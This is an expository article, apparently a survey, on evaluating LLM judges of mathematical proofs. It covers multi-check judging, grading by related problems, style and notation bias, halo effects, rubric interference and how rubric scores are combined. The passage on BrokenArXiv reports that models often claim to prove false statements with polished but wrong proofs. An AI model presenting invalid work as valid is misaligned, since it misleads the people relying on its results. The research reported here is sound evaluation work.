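| Method | Flawed proofs accepted (percent) | Valid proofs rejected (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| One check of the whole proof | 34 | 8 |
| Up to seven checks, rejecting on any fault | 18 | 15 |

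The method roughly halved the number of flawed proofs the judge accepted, without using a marking scheme or reference solution. Taking a majority vote over more readings, by contrast, hardly changed the results on a 300-proof subset.

Huang and colleagues' approach worked, whereas NVIDIA's step-by-step judging did very badly on F1. NVIDIA's step-by-step judge would still do badly on the balanced score that Huang and colleagues use, which combines the share of valid proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected. It would get about 0.53, compared with about 0.85 for NVIDIA's whole-proof judge. The main difference is that the step-by-step judge rejected 64 percent of the valid proofs, while the whole-proof judge rejected 15 percent. A proof with many steps gives a step-by-step judge many chances to flag an error that isn't there, whereas Huang and colleagues limited the number of checks.

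The two studies also used different thresholds for a valid proof. Huang and colleagues counted a proof as valid only if it had all 7 points. A judge that rejects a 6-point proof for a small error is therefore counted as correct in their experiment but wrong in NVIDIA's.

Some of the proofs that human graders marked valid and the pessimistic judges rejected may have been invalid. Huang and colleagues reviewed rejections that contradicted the human grades and sorted them by whether the judge's objection was right.

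| Judge | Critical error | Minor error | Unfounded objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

The researchers were checking their own method, so an independent review would be more convincing. If they are right, the experts missed many errors that the stronger judges caught, and the strict rule does less harm than the table of results suggests. The rule is much less suitable for Qwen3-30B, because almost all of that model's objections in the sample were unfounded.

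Pandit and colleagues designed their 2025 benchmark Hard2Verify to test judgments of individual steps. It has 200 difficult problems from competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam, with solutions written by strong models and checked by humans. The step labels can show whether a judge objected to a step that was wrong.

Huang and colleagues used Hard2Verify only to test verdicts on whole solutions, so their results don't measure how well the judges located errors. On Hard2Verify and the two other collections they used, strong and weak judges accepted similar shares of valid proofs but differed widely in the share of flawed proofs they caught. Earlier, Pandit and colleagues also found that good judges differed from poor ones in their ability to detect errors.

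### When nobody has a marking scheme

*Judging What We Cannot Solve* tests a method for research mathematics that measures how much a proposed solution helps a model solve related problems whose answers are already known. The idea is that a sound solution contains a method that works on similar problems, while a flawed one is more likely to mislead the model. This approach needs no marking scheme and doesn't require a judge to find the error.

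The model reads the original problem and one proposed solution, then attempts the related problems. If there are $m$ related problems and the model tries each one $T$ times, the score of solution $C$ is

$$\hat U(C)=\frac{1}{mT}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T}v_{jt}$$

where $v_{jt}$ is 1 if attempt $t$ at problem $j$ gives the right answer and 0 otherwise. In other words, the score is the model's success rate with that solution as a guide.

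Suppose the proposed solution is a flawed proof that √2 + √3 is irrational, based on the false rule that the sum of two irrational numbers is always irrational. A related question could be whether $(1+\sqrt2)+(1-\sqrt2)$ is irrational. The rule gives the answer "yes", but the sum is 2. A model that follows the rule gets the question wrong, and the solution's score falls. Asking about √5 + √7 wouldn't expose the error, because that sum is irrational, so the rule gives the right answer. The method therefore depends on choosing related problems where the error leads to a wrong answer.

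Son, Yang and colleagues tested their method on 70 research-level problems written by university faculty. For each problem, they collected nine model-written solutions, four correct and five wrong. The faculty also wrote up to two variants of each problem, which they designed to be straightforward for anyone who understood the original.

One example problem reduces to counting left cells, which are certain subsets of a symmetry group. The correct answer is 11,504. A wrong solution reduced the problem correctly but then counted a different kind of object and got 170. A variant of the problem requires the same count for another group, where the model could confuse the two kinds of object again.

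For comparison, the researchers used the same models as ordinary judges, which rated each solution from 1 to 10 without a marking scheme. They ran each judge 64 times per solution to match the amount of computation the new method used. The table shows how often the top-ranked solution was correct. Choosing one of the nine at random would give a correct solution 44 percent of the time. The table also shows AUC, the chance that a correct solution ranks above an incorrect one, which would be 50 percent for a random ranking.

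| Model | Top choice correct, as judge | Top choice correct, related problems | AUC, as judge | AUC, related problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 67.2 | 76.3 | 71.4 | 79.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 72.1 | 74.6 | 69.0 | 79.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 62.6 | 73.4 | 69.5 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 61.3 | 75.8 | 65.8 | 76.2 |

The new method did better on both measures with every model, though the gain in AUC for Qwen3-235B was small. Qwen3-235B did worse on another measure, the share of correct solutions ranked in the top five, which fell from 80.0 to 74.2 percent. The new method also beat four reward models. One of them, AceMath-72B-RM, had an AUC of 20.8 percent, so it usually ranked wrong solutions above correct ones.

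The advantage was clearest on problems that the model mostly failed to solve itself, which are also where ordinary judges have the most trouble. On these problems, scores from related problems separated correct solutions from wrong ones better than the judges' ratings did.

But the method still needs experts who understand the original problem well enough to write useful variants and work out their answers. Son and colleagues paid about $600 for each set of a problem, its variants and their solutions. These experts may also be able to write a marking scheme, and Son and colleagues didn't compare their method with a judge that has one.

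The score also measures whether a solution is useful, which is different from whether it is valid. A manuscript with a wrong sign, like the ones OpenAI withdrew, might still teach a model a technique that works on related problems. The manuscript could then score well even though its argument fails.

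## Does good formatting raise the score?

A judge may also accept a flawed proof because it looks like a good one. The false answer about √2 + √3 came in neat numbered steps. If the same sentences appeared in one untidy paragraph with the symbols spelled out in words, the false step would still be there, so a grader of correctness should give both versions the same score. Critics of overall scores suspect that the neat version would score higher.

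To state this exactly, let $s(m,f)$ be the score a judge gives to the mathematics $m$ in the format $f$. The effect of style is

$$\Delta=s(m,f_{\text{neat}})-s(m,f_{\text{plain}})$$

with the same $m$ in both terms. "Style" here can mean layout, dense notation or an assured tone. A positive $\Delta$ does the most harm when the proof is false, since it can lift the proof above the pass mark.

A small effect can be appropriate, because some scores are meant to include clarity. On the experts' scale in QEDBench, for example, a proof must be easy to follow to get full marks. But if the score is supposed to indicate only whether the theorem has been proved, $\Delta$ should be zero.

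### Why style might influence a judge

Good writing used to be some evidence of good mathematics. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, says in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* that terrible mathematicians also used to write mathematics terribly and emphasise the wrong things. "AI has broken that signal," he says, warning that people may accept AI-written arguments because they look rigorous. Ken Ono, one of the mathematicians who tested OpenAI's o4-mini at a private meeting in 2025, acknowledged that its convincing answers might be wrong.

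Language models learned from human writing, so they may have learned the same signal. A reward model can learn it from preference data, as in the earlier example with a formatting weight. A prompted judge has no explicit weight for formatting, but when it can't determine whether an argument works, it may score the argument by how it looks.

Good formatting is an especially unreliable sign of correctness in proofs written by models. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) reports that models often produce elegant-looking but incorrect proofs when they fail to solve a problem. MathArena's BrokenArXiv benchmark gives some idea of how often models claim to prove false statements. It asks them to prove statements from recent research papers that have been altered to make them false. A model gets full marks for pointing out that the statement is false or admitting that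 it can't prove it. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports scores of 71.7 percent for GPT-5.5, 37.7 percent for GPT-5.4 and 4.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

Models that write more clearly may also be better at mathematics, so a correlation between style and score wouldn't show that judges reward style. MathArena's human graders found GPT-5.4's proofs for the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad consistently easier to follow than those of other models. GPT-5.4 also scored 95.2 percent, far above most of the others. A judge that ignored style would still give higher scores to the clearer proofs in a collection like this.

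### Dense notation in QEDBench

Gonzalez and colleagues looked for signs of "proof by intimidation" in QEDBench, their collection of university-level proofs with expert grades. They measured the density of LaTeX, the markup mathematicians use to typeset formulas. A proof dense with symbols, equations and commands can look rigorous even if its logic is broken. They then correlated density with the judges' scores and reported the results for three of the seven judges. The last column of the table is the square of the correlation, the share of the variation in scores that density could account for.

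| Judge | Correlation between density and score | Share of variation in scores (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Max | +0.169 | 2.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.157 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | −0.036 | 0.1 |

The first two correlations are statistically significant, but with more than 1,300 proofs even a weak correlation can be. The third isn't significant.

These effects are small. If a judge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 on QEDBench's scale from 0 to 1, a correlation of 0.169 means that a proof one standard deviation denser than average scores about 0.04 higher. The gap between a failing 0.75 and a passing 0.9 is more than three times as large. Dense notation can explain very little of why Llama 4 Maverick accepted about three-quarters of the flawed proofs.

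Even the small effects could have another cause. Gonzalez and colleagues don't describe adjusting for the experts' grades or for which of the five models wrote the proof. Suppose better models use more notation, so that density correlates with the experts' grades at 0.28, and the judge's scores correlate with those grades at 0.6. Density will then correlate with the judge's scores at about $0.28\times0.6\approx0.17$, even if the judge responds only to quality.

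However, GPT-5.2 Pro's result counts against this explanation. The model graded the same proofs, and its scores had a correlation of 0.69 with the experts' grades. If dense proofs were better, GPT-5.2 Pro should have given them higher scores too, unless it also marked proofs down for density. Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick were therefore probably responding to density itself, or to something that tends to accompany it, such as length or one model's way of writing.

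The judges may differ because they reach their scores differently. QEDBench required each judge to output a score before writing a justification. GPT-5.2 Pro can reason privately before it answers, but Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick had to give a number almost immediately, which left them less opportunity to check the logic and perhaps more reason to rely on appearance. QEDBench didn't test this explanation.

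The same study did adjust for proof quality when it tested whether judges favour proofs from their own model family, which might happen if they score their own style more highly. After accounting for the experts' grades and each judge's general strictness, the largest effect was 0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1, for Gemini. The other three families had effects between −0.014 and −0.002. A similar analysis of LaTeX density would have been more informative than the plain correlations.

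### Rewriting the proof and keeping the mathematics

An experiment can measure $\Delta$ much more directly. Researchers rewrite a proof in another style while keeping every claim and inference, then have the judge grade both versions. If the rewriting hasn't changed the mathematics, any systematic change in the score must come from the style.

MathArena included the first half of this experiment in its grading of the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rewrote every proof in a style called "Accurate Writer", which is formal, concise and correctly typeset. According to the prompt, the aim is to test whether graders are "biased by superficial aspects of the writing style".

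The prompt is meant to keep the mathematics unchanged. The rewriter can remove a restatement of the problem, but it can't add or drop a calculation, correct a mistake or complete an unfinished argument. It also has to keep any abandoned attempts in the original. The researchers checked by hand that Gemini followed these instructions reliably.

But *Beyond Benchmarks* doesn't report how the scores changed. The researchers say they ran no detailed studies of how well the procedure reduces bias, because these would have needed much more human grading. The reported results therefore aren't enough to calculate $\Delta$, although the design could be used to measure it.

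They do show how judges behave once every proof has the same style. Three judges graded the rewritten proofs with a marking scheme, and the researchers combined their grades into a jury score. People then reviewed every solution. The table gives the resulting scores, in percent, for the three models that were also judges.

| Grader | Proofs by GPT-5.4 | Proofs by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Proofs by Claude Opus 4.6 |
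|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | 95.2 | 74.4 | 47.0 |
| Jury | 95.2 | 73.8 | 46.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.8 | 74.4 | 47.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.8 | 80.4 | 58.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 95.2 | 85.7 | 66.1 |

Gemini scored Claude's proofs 19 percentage points too high, or about 1.3 points out of 7 per proof. All the proofs had been through the same rewriting, so differences in style between the models can't explain this. Some judges are evidently too generous for other reasons. GPT-5.4's agreement with the human reviewers is less impressive than it looks, because the reviewers could read the judges' explanations before settling on a grade.

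Giving every proof the same style makes comparisons between models fairer. Random grading errors average out over many proofs, but a preference for one model's style doesn't. If a judge gives a model an extra half point on each proof for tidy writing, the model's average will be half a point too high whether the judge grades 30 proofs or 3,000.

The procedure is less obviously useful for deciding whether a single proof is valid. The "Accurate Writer" style is polished, so a clumsy false proof will look more professional after rewriting. If judges reward polish, this could make them accept more false proofs. Rewriting everything in a plain style would avoid the problem, though it might make sound proofs harder to follow.

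Mao and colleagues graded rewritten versions of students' answers, but only answers that Gemini had already misgraded. Tidying fixed few of the grading errors, and only two of the 72 answers then received exactly the expert's score. The study reports the size of the errors but not whether the scores rose or fell, so it can't show whether tidying an ordinary proof earns extra points.

The rewriting also did not make the students' mistakes look more like a model's. When Mao and colleagues restyled the individual steps, the average predictability of the faulty ones fell from 0.11 to 0.06, even further from the figure for models' own mistakes. The students' reasoning was evidently what made their answers unusual.

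### When the content is identical

The evidence for a style effect is stronger outside proof grading. The 2024 benchmark RM-Bench tested whether reward models could tell good answers from subtly wrong ones when the answers also differed in style. When style favoured the wrong answer, even leading reward models did worse than random guessing.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) later found a similar preference in prompted judges. It showed five models pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and the other in Markdown, a simple markup for headings, lists and bold text. On a scale where 0 means no preference, the bias towards Markdown was 0.76 and 0.72 for two Google models, 0.68 for a Claude model and 0.40 for a Llama model. GPT-4o was nearly neutral at 0.10. By comparison, the order of the answers had an effect of at most 0.04.

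To check whether Markdown is just easier to read, two people also compared 30 of the pairs. They preferred the Markdown version 57 percent of the time on average, while four of the five judges preferred it 73 to 97 percent of the time. Thirty pairs is a small sample, but a gap of up to 40 percentage points is hard to explain by chance.

A judge can strongly prefer one of two answers that differ only in formatting even when their scores are almost the same. Suppose it would give the plain version 5.00 points and the Markdown version 5.01. If it has to choose, it will pick Markdown every time, although $\Delta$ is only 0.01. A difference that small can decide between two equally good proofs, but it would almost never make a false proof beat a correct one. To measure how much error good formatting can hide, researchers have to pair a tidy false proof with an untidy correct one, as RM-Bench did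 with other kinds of answers.

### Scoring quality apart from correctness

A possible remedy is to give presentation its own score. Petrov and colleagues come closest to this for proofs with their benchmark ProofRank, which compares the quality of proofs only after checking that they are correct. It has 382 competition problems with known final answers and five measures of quality:

- *Conciseness*: how little of the text is unnecessary.
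- *Computational ease*: how well the proof avoids long calculations and case checks.
- *Cognitive simplicity*: how easy the techniques and connections are to follow.
- *Diversity*: how many different techniques a model uses when it solves the same problem several times.
- *Adaptivity*: whether a model can produce a correct proof by a technique the user requests.

None of these is formatting, although the first three affect how a proof reads. To measure conciseness, a model shortens the proof $p$ as much as it can without changing the argument. If $\tilde p$ is the shortened version and $|p|$ is the number of words in $p$, the ratio is

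$$C(p)=\frac{|p|}{|\tilde p|}$$

ProofRank measures conciseness by the ratio of a proof's original length to its shortened length, which avoids penalising a proof that is long because the problem requires it. A 150-word proof that shrinks to 100 words has a ratio of 1.5 and counts as more concise than a 350-word proof that shrinks to 100 words, which has a ratio of 3.5. ProofRank treats two proofs as equally concise if their ratios differ by no more than 10 percent.

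The ratio averaged 3.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the wordiest model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's proofs were the most concise and contained the least computation, and GPT-5.6 Sol was the best at following a requested technique.

Across all the models, most of the quality measures correlated only weakly with accuracy, although the most accurate models came first on four of the five. GLM-5 was reasonably accurate but did poorly on most of the quality measures, and Qwen3.5-397B did better on them than you would expect from its low accuracy.

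A presentation score would do less harm if well-presented proofs were nearly always correct, because the points would mostly go to correct proofs anyway. The link seems weak, so many of the points could go to models that are often wrong. The evidence for this is indirect, because ProofRank compares models with each other and doesn't measure layout.

Pursuing qualities other than correctness can also make proofs less reliable. Petrov and colleagues could change the conciseness, computational ease and cognitive simplicity of proofs by prompting, but doing so often moderately reduced correctness. A grader that gives points for such qualities could therefore lead a model to produce somewhat less accurate proofs.

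It also isn't always clear which kind of presentation should earn more points. An expert may want a short proof, while a student may need every step. Petrov and colleagues consider adaptivity the only one of their five measures on which more is always better. A rubric that scores "clarity" has to specify the intended reader, or different judges may reward opposite qualities.

ProofRank can't show whether polish misleads a judge of correctness, because it excludes the polished but false proofs needed to test this. To check correctness, it uses GPT-OSS-120B to compare the final answer with the known one and then check that the solution is complete. This check was right for 93.5 percent of 200 sampled solutions.

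### Would a separate presentation score help?

Supporters of separate criteria hope that if the judge scores presentation separately, its impression of the style won't affect the accuracy score. But asking about presentation could also draw the judge's attention to it. And even if style affects the accuracy score less, the total may still reward style, because presentation now earns points directly.

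Suppose that tidying a proof raises an overall judge's score by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. A second judge gives separate scores, and the same tidying raises its accuracy score by only 0.01 but its presentation score by 0.50. If accuracy has a weight of 0.75 and presentation 0.25, the total rises by

$$0.75\times0.01+0.25\times0.50\approx0.13$$

Separate criteria made the accuracy score much less sensitive to style, but tidying a proof now adds more than twice as much to the total as it did to the single overall score. With these numbers, the total is less sensitive to style than the single score only if presentation is weighted below about 8 percent. For grading correctness, it is safest to record the presentation score but leave it out of the total, which reduces the effect of tidying to 0.01.

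MathArena tried to keep style out of the score by instructing judges in its prompt not to comment on writing style, formatting or clarity. This is simpler than scoring style separately, but a judge can obey the instruction and still be influenced by these qualities.

None of QEDBench, MathArena and ProofRank compares an overall score with a separate presentation score. A direct test would need both correct and false proofs, each in a tidy and an untidy version with the same mathematics. The same judge would give each version an overall score, then separate scores for accuracy and presentation. If tidiness raised the accuracy scores of false proofs less than it raised their overall scores, that would be good evidence that separate scoring helps.

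## Are separately judged criteria really separate?

A separate accuracy score helps only if the judge bases it on the proof's accuracy. Suppose a judge reads the tidy false proof about √2 + √3, likes it, and gives it 0.9 each for accuracy, completeness and clarity. All three scores reflect the same impression, and any weighted average of them is 0.9, despite the proof's false claim about sums.

Most direct tests of this problem come from essays, chat answers and instruction following, and only some of their findings carry over to proofs. The validity of a step is less a matter of opinion than the organisation of an essay, so a judge that can check the step should find it easier to ignore the style. But the criteria for a proof also depend on each other logically, whereas an essay's score for ideas shouldn't fall because of its spelling. If a judge finds that the claim about sums is false,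 it should lower the completeness score too, because the proof no longer contains a sufficient argument.

### Measuring the halo effect

The *halo effect* is the tendency for a rater's general impression, or their judgment on one criterion, to influence their scores on other criteria. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described it in human raters in 1920.

Scores on two criteria can be highly correlated without a halo effect. Good mathematicians tend to write proofs that are both accurate and complete, so even a perfect judge's scores for the two would rise together. To detect a halo effect, researchers estimate how much of each score reflects the quality of the work, then examine the rest.

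Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, used a model from educational testing for this. Leaving out a term for repeated runs, it says that when judge $j$ scores essay $n$ on criterion $d$,

$$\log\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}}=\theta_n-\alpha_j-\delta_d-\tau_k$$

where $P_k$ is the probability of the $k$-th score on the scale. The essay's quality is $\theta_n$, the judge's severity is $\alpha_j$, the difficulty of the criterion is $\delta_d$, and $\tau_k$ is the difficulty of moving up from one score to the next. The fitted model gives an expected score for each essay and criterion. The *residual* is the actual score minus the expected one, divided by its standard deviation. *Residual halo* is the average correlation between a judge's residuals on different criteria.

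The residual correlation between clarity and accuracy is high if a judge is unexpectedly generous about clarity whenever it is unexpectedly generous about accuracy, and zero if its generosity about one is unrelated to its generosity about the other. The method is imperfect because the model gives each essay a single level of quality. When an essay has excellent ideas but poor grammar, some of that real difference ends up in the residuals.

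In the audit, published in August 2026, twelve judges scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam on five criteria, all in one call. The mean residual correlation between criteria was 0.264, ranging from 0.15 for two Claude Sonnet models to 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. The raw correlations were much higher, from 0.48 to 0.79, so much of the apparent overlap probably comes from the essays themselves.

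It is hard to say whether 0.264 is a lot. Sunkavalli first compared it with trained people who had graded two sets of English essays. Their residual correlations were between 0 and 0.07 on one set and 0.26 on the other, which suggested that the judges had at least as strong a halo as people. But the language and the criteria were different. When the judges graded the same English essays on the same criteria as the people, the result reversed:

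| Essay set | Median judge | First human rater | Second human rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Second set | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.59 |

The human scores had not changed, but their residual correlations rose because Sunkavalli fitted one model to people and judges together. The measure evidently depends heavily on which other raters the model includes, and Sunkavalli regards the human comparison as unresolved.

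In a more informative comparison, six of the cheaper judges regraded 125 essays, this time with a separate call for each criterion. Their median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved. The test was exploratory, added after the planned analysis, but the drop is large.

Separate calls hide the other criteria from the judge, but they didn't remove the halo completely, perhaps because the judge still reads the whole essay each time and can form the same general impression. A judge would also see a proof's neat layout in every call, including the one about accuracy.

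A judge with less halo doesn't necessarily give better total scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a halo of 0.15 and Nova 2 Lite had one of 0.49, but their totals correlated almost equally well with the human totals, at 0.51 and 0.50. Halo matters more to someone who wants to know what is wrong with an essay than to someone who only wants to rank essays. All twelve judges had to give their scores almost immediately, so a judge that reasons at length about a proof before scoring it might behave differently.

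### When one criterion changes the verdict on another

A judge's verdict on a criterion can also change with the other criteria in the same call, which *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* calls *rubric interference*. Let $M(c,R)[r]$ be the judge's verdict on criterion $r$ when it grades answer $c$ with the list of criteria $R$. A judge without interference satisfies

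$$M(c,R)[r]=M(c,R')[r]$$

for any two lists $R$ and $R'$ that contain $r$. The researchers tested this by comparing a criterion judged alone with the same criterion in a full list, and a shorter list with a longer one. They also shuffled the list and added irrelevant criteria from other conversations.

On the medical benchmark HealthBench, Qwen3-32B judged criteria both one at a time and together in a list. The two methods gave the same verdict 88.7 percent of the time, but they matched on every criterion for only 36 percent of the answers. The second figure is much lower because every verdict has to match. If each of ten verdicts had an independent 88.7 percent chance of matching, all ten would match only about 30 percent of the time. When the researchers repeated an evaluation, the models gave the same verdict at least 98 percent of the time, so chance explains little of the difference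 between the two methods.

Interference grew with the number of criteria judged together. On ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions with criteria scored from 0 to 4, Qwen3-32B's scores for two criteria judged together differed by an average of 0.20 points from the scores it gave when judging each criterion alone. With eight criteria, the average difference was 0.36 points.

A halo pulls scores together, but interference can also push them apart. In one example, Qwen3-14B graded a plausible but imprecise answer with no citation. When it judged each criterion alone, comprehension and factuality both got 3 out of 5. When it judged them together with readability, comprehension rose to 4 and factuality fell to 2. A low correlation between criteria therefore doesn't guarantee that the judge scored them independently.

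To fix this, the researchers train the judge to reason about each criterion in a list as it would if that criterion were alone. The judge first grades an answer on the full list. A slowly updated copy of the judge then reads each part of the analysis with only the relevant criterion, and training moves the judge's word probabilities towards the copy's. This requires no human grades. The table shows the percentage of answers for which every verdict matched the one given when that criterion was judged alone.

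| Judge | HealthBench, before | HealthBench, after | ResearchQA, before | ResearchQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 18 | 12 | 34 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22 | 34 | 22 | 59 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34 | 38 | 23 | 52 |
| Qwen3-32B | 36 | 36 | 25 | 42 |

The training made most of the judges more consistent, but not clearly more accurate. On HealthBench, the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as an outside reference. When judging a full list, Qwen3-8B's agreement with GPT-4.1 fell from 77.3 to 73.1 percent after training, while the other three judges' agreement rose by 0.4 to 2.9 points.

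Before training, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B agreed with GPT-4.1 more often when they judged the criteria together than when they judged each one separately. GPT-4.1 can be wrong too, but this result is a reason not to assume that the separate verdicts are correct. The researchers acknowledge that seeing related criteria together may sometimes help a judge.

With proofs, the judgment on one criterion often should affect the judgment on another. A judge asked only about completeness might accept "the sum of two irrational numbers is always irrational" as the reason the proof needs. If the same judge has just marked that claim false under accuracy, it has good reason to mark the proof incomplete too. A judge that ignores its earlier findings can repeat GPT-5-mini's mistake with the cupcake problem and give credit for steps that rely on a definition it has already found to be wrong. A proof grader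 has to let the errors it finds affect its other judgments while keeping its general impression of the proof out of them.

### One call or several?

The usual way to avoid interference is to judge each criterion in its own call. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* measured the benefits and drawbacks of doing this, using judgments collected in September 2026. Three fairly cheap models gave about 5,000 verdicts on essays, dialogues, chat answers and chemistry answers, all with human labels. Each model first judged one criterion per call, and later judged the whole rubric in one call, giving a separate verdict on each criterion.

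| Judge | Accuracy with one call minus accuracy with several (points) | Verdicts that differ between the methods (percent) | Verdicts that change when the same whole-rubric call is repeated (percent) | Cost of several calls relative to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +1.5 | 24.3 | 13.8 | 1.82 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +1.4 | 11.6 | 7.4 | 1.79 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +0.3 | 22.6 | 12.1 | 1.23 |

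If anything, judging all the criteria together in one call was slightly more accurate. But the advantage for Luna and Gemini came from one collection of essays by learners of English, where each gained about 6 points. Without those essays, their differences were −0.5 and −0.7 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Across the 27 combinations of judge and collection, one call did better in 13, worse in 11 and the same in three. Only the two gains on the learners' essays remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

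The chemistry answers are the closest to proofs, because the judges marked them against a checklist specific to each question, much like a marking scheme. The three differences for these answers were −0.9, +0.7 and +2.2 points, and none was significant.

Changing the method changed many verdicts, more than repeating the same call would have. But it corrected only about as many verdicts as it made wrong. The two sets of runs took place eight days apart, so model updates could also explain some of the changes.

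Judging each criterion in a separate call took 4.9 times as many requests but cost less than twice as much. The judges had to reason about every criterion under either method, and that reasoning made up much of the cost. For Luna and DeepSeek, reusing stored parts of the prompt also made the extra requests cheaper. However, proofs are longer than most of these answers, and each extra call includes the whole proof again.

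Separate calls can be less accurate than a joint call when judges have to explain their verdicts. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of twelve judges, compared the two methods using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each verdict. With explanations required, separate calls scored 3.0 points lower than a joint call. Without explanations, the difference was only 0.2 points.

In separate calls, asking for an explanation lowered the score for truthfulness, the criterion most like factual accuracy, by 4.6 points. This was the largest drop, and naturalness hardly changed. Asking for a written explanation may therefore also hurt when accuracy is judged in its own call. The result may not apply to proofs, where a judge can often verify a claim by working through it, whereas checking a chat answer usually depends more on what the model already knows.

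### Several scores against one overall score

None of these comparisons includes a judge that gives only an overall score. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) included one for essays and for answers that had to follow instructions. They measured agreement with people using Kendall's tau, which compares rankings.

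For instruction following, the overall judge rated each answer from 1 to 5. The other judges answered yes-or-no questions about whether the answer met each requirement, either in separate calls or all in one call.

| Judge | Overall rating | Questions in separate calls | Questions in one call |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.536 | 0.464 | 0.167 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.470 | 0.445 | 0.166 |

The very poor results for splitting the task in the last column came mostly from putting all the questions in one call. The judges then tended to answer "yes" to everything, while their answers in separate calls were more like people's. A proof judge with the same tendency would mark every item in a marking scheme as satisfied.

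The smaller gap between the overall rating and the separate calls is harder to interpret because the overall scores are compared with people's overall ratings, while the yes-or-no answers are compared with people's yes-or-no answers. The results don't support the idea that separate questions are better, but they don't show that an overall rating is more accurate either.

Separate criteria did slightly better than an overall score on one of three essay tasks, whose overall rubric was especially complex. When GPT-4o scored five qualities in one call, its agreement with people was between 0.439 and 0.464 on four of them and 0.388 on the fifth, spelling and other conventions, compared with 0.437 for its overall score. Llama did worse on all five qualities than on its overall score. Adding example essays and context, and using separate calls, raised GPT-4o's agreement to between 0.472 and 0.554,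 so better instructions helped more than the split alone.

Huynh and colleagues also checked whether a judge's separate scores ranked the essays in the same order as its overall score. They counted one essay as better than another if it scored at least as well on every quality and higher on at least one. On the complex essay task, the tau between the two rankings was 0.75 for GPT-4o with one call, 0.76 for GPT-4o with separate calls, and 0.59 for people.

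They take this as a sign that the judge has a consistent understanding of essay quality. It could equally mean that all its scores reflect the same general impression, and separate calls did not reduce the overlap. The human figure may also be low because different people gave the overall and separate scores.

### When judges agree with each other but not with people

If several judges disagree about a criterion, its wording may be unclear. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested whether fixing the wording makes the judges better. They split rubrics into smaller criteria, found the ones five judges disagreed about most, and had a model rewrite them without seeing any human grades.

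On a collection of news summaries, agreement between the judges rose from 0.577 to 0.646 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Their tau with the experts went from 0.501 to 0.494, well within the margin of error. Rewriting the same number of other criteria, chosen at random, hardly affected agreement between the judges. Tau with the experts was slightly higher, at 0.516, but that could be chance.

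The rewriting had no clear effect on medical answers or dialogues. This isn't surprising for the medical answers, because the rewritten criteria applied to only 15 percent of the judgments.

Rewriting an unclear criterion can make judges agree more without making them more accurate, because their disagreement doesn't show which reading the experts had in mind. Suppose a rubric says that a proof must "justify the results it uses". Some judges accept a well-known theorem cited by name, while others want a proof of it. Changing the criterion to "prove every result used" would make the judges agree, but if the experts allow standard theorems, the judges would now all reject proofs that the experts accept. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find the unclear criteria, then using a few human grades or the graders' original instructions to decide what those criteria should mean.

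Even a clear criterion can produce the wrong verdict. In a preliminary check, a medical criterion required an answer to ask no follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the answer failed because it asked some, but then marked the criterion as met. A criterion such as "the proof contains no unproved claims" could cause the same mistake, so checking that the verdict matches the explanation is worthwhile.

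Judges can also agree because they make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels on all seven collections with graded scales. The three language models also gave the same wrong answer 96 percent of the time on the 84 most confident errors of Jev, a fast classifier that returns probabilities instead of text. If their errors had been independent, they would have matched Jev's about 50 percent of the time. Taking the median verdict of several judges never significantly improved on the best single judge.

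For proofs, shared mistakes are most dangerous when all the judges overlook the same flaw. Suppose three judges each miss 30 percent of fatal errors. If they miss them independently, 2.7 percent of the flawed proofs get past all three, but if they always miss the same ones, 30 percent do, even though the judges agree on every proof. Nobody can detect this problem from their agreement alone, so somebody has to test the judges on proofs whose errors are already known.

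## How should the criteria be combined?

Even when a judge scores every criterion correctly, a false proof can still pass if the formula that combines the scores lets high marks on one criterion make up for a fatal fault in another.

One false proof that √2 + √3 is irrational relies on the claim that two irrational numbers always have an irrational sum. A judge might score it from 0 to 10 on five criteria, giving it 10 for coverage (here, only whether the answer addresses everything in the problem), 0 for factual accuracy, 2 for valid inference, 10 for clarity and 10 for formatting. The mean is 6.4, so the proof passes if the pass mark is 6, even though the judge found the false claim.

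### Sums, minimums and vetoes

The mean is a weighted sum with equal weights. If criterion $i$ has the score $s_i$ and the weight $w_i$, and the weights add up to 1, the weighted sum is

$$S_{\text{sum}}=\sum_i w_i s_i$$

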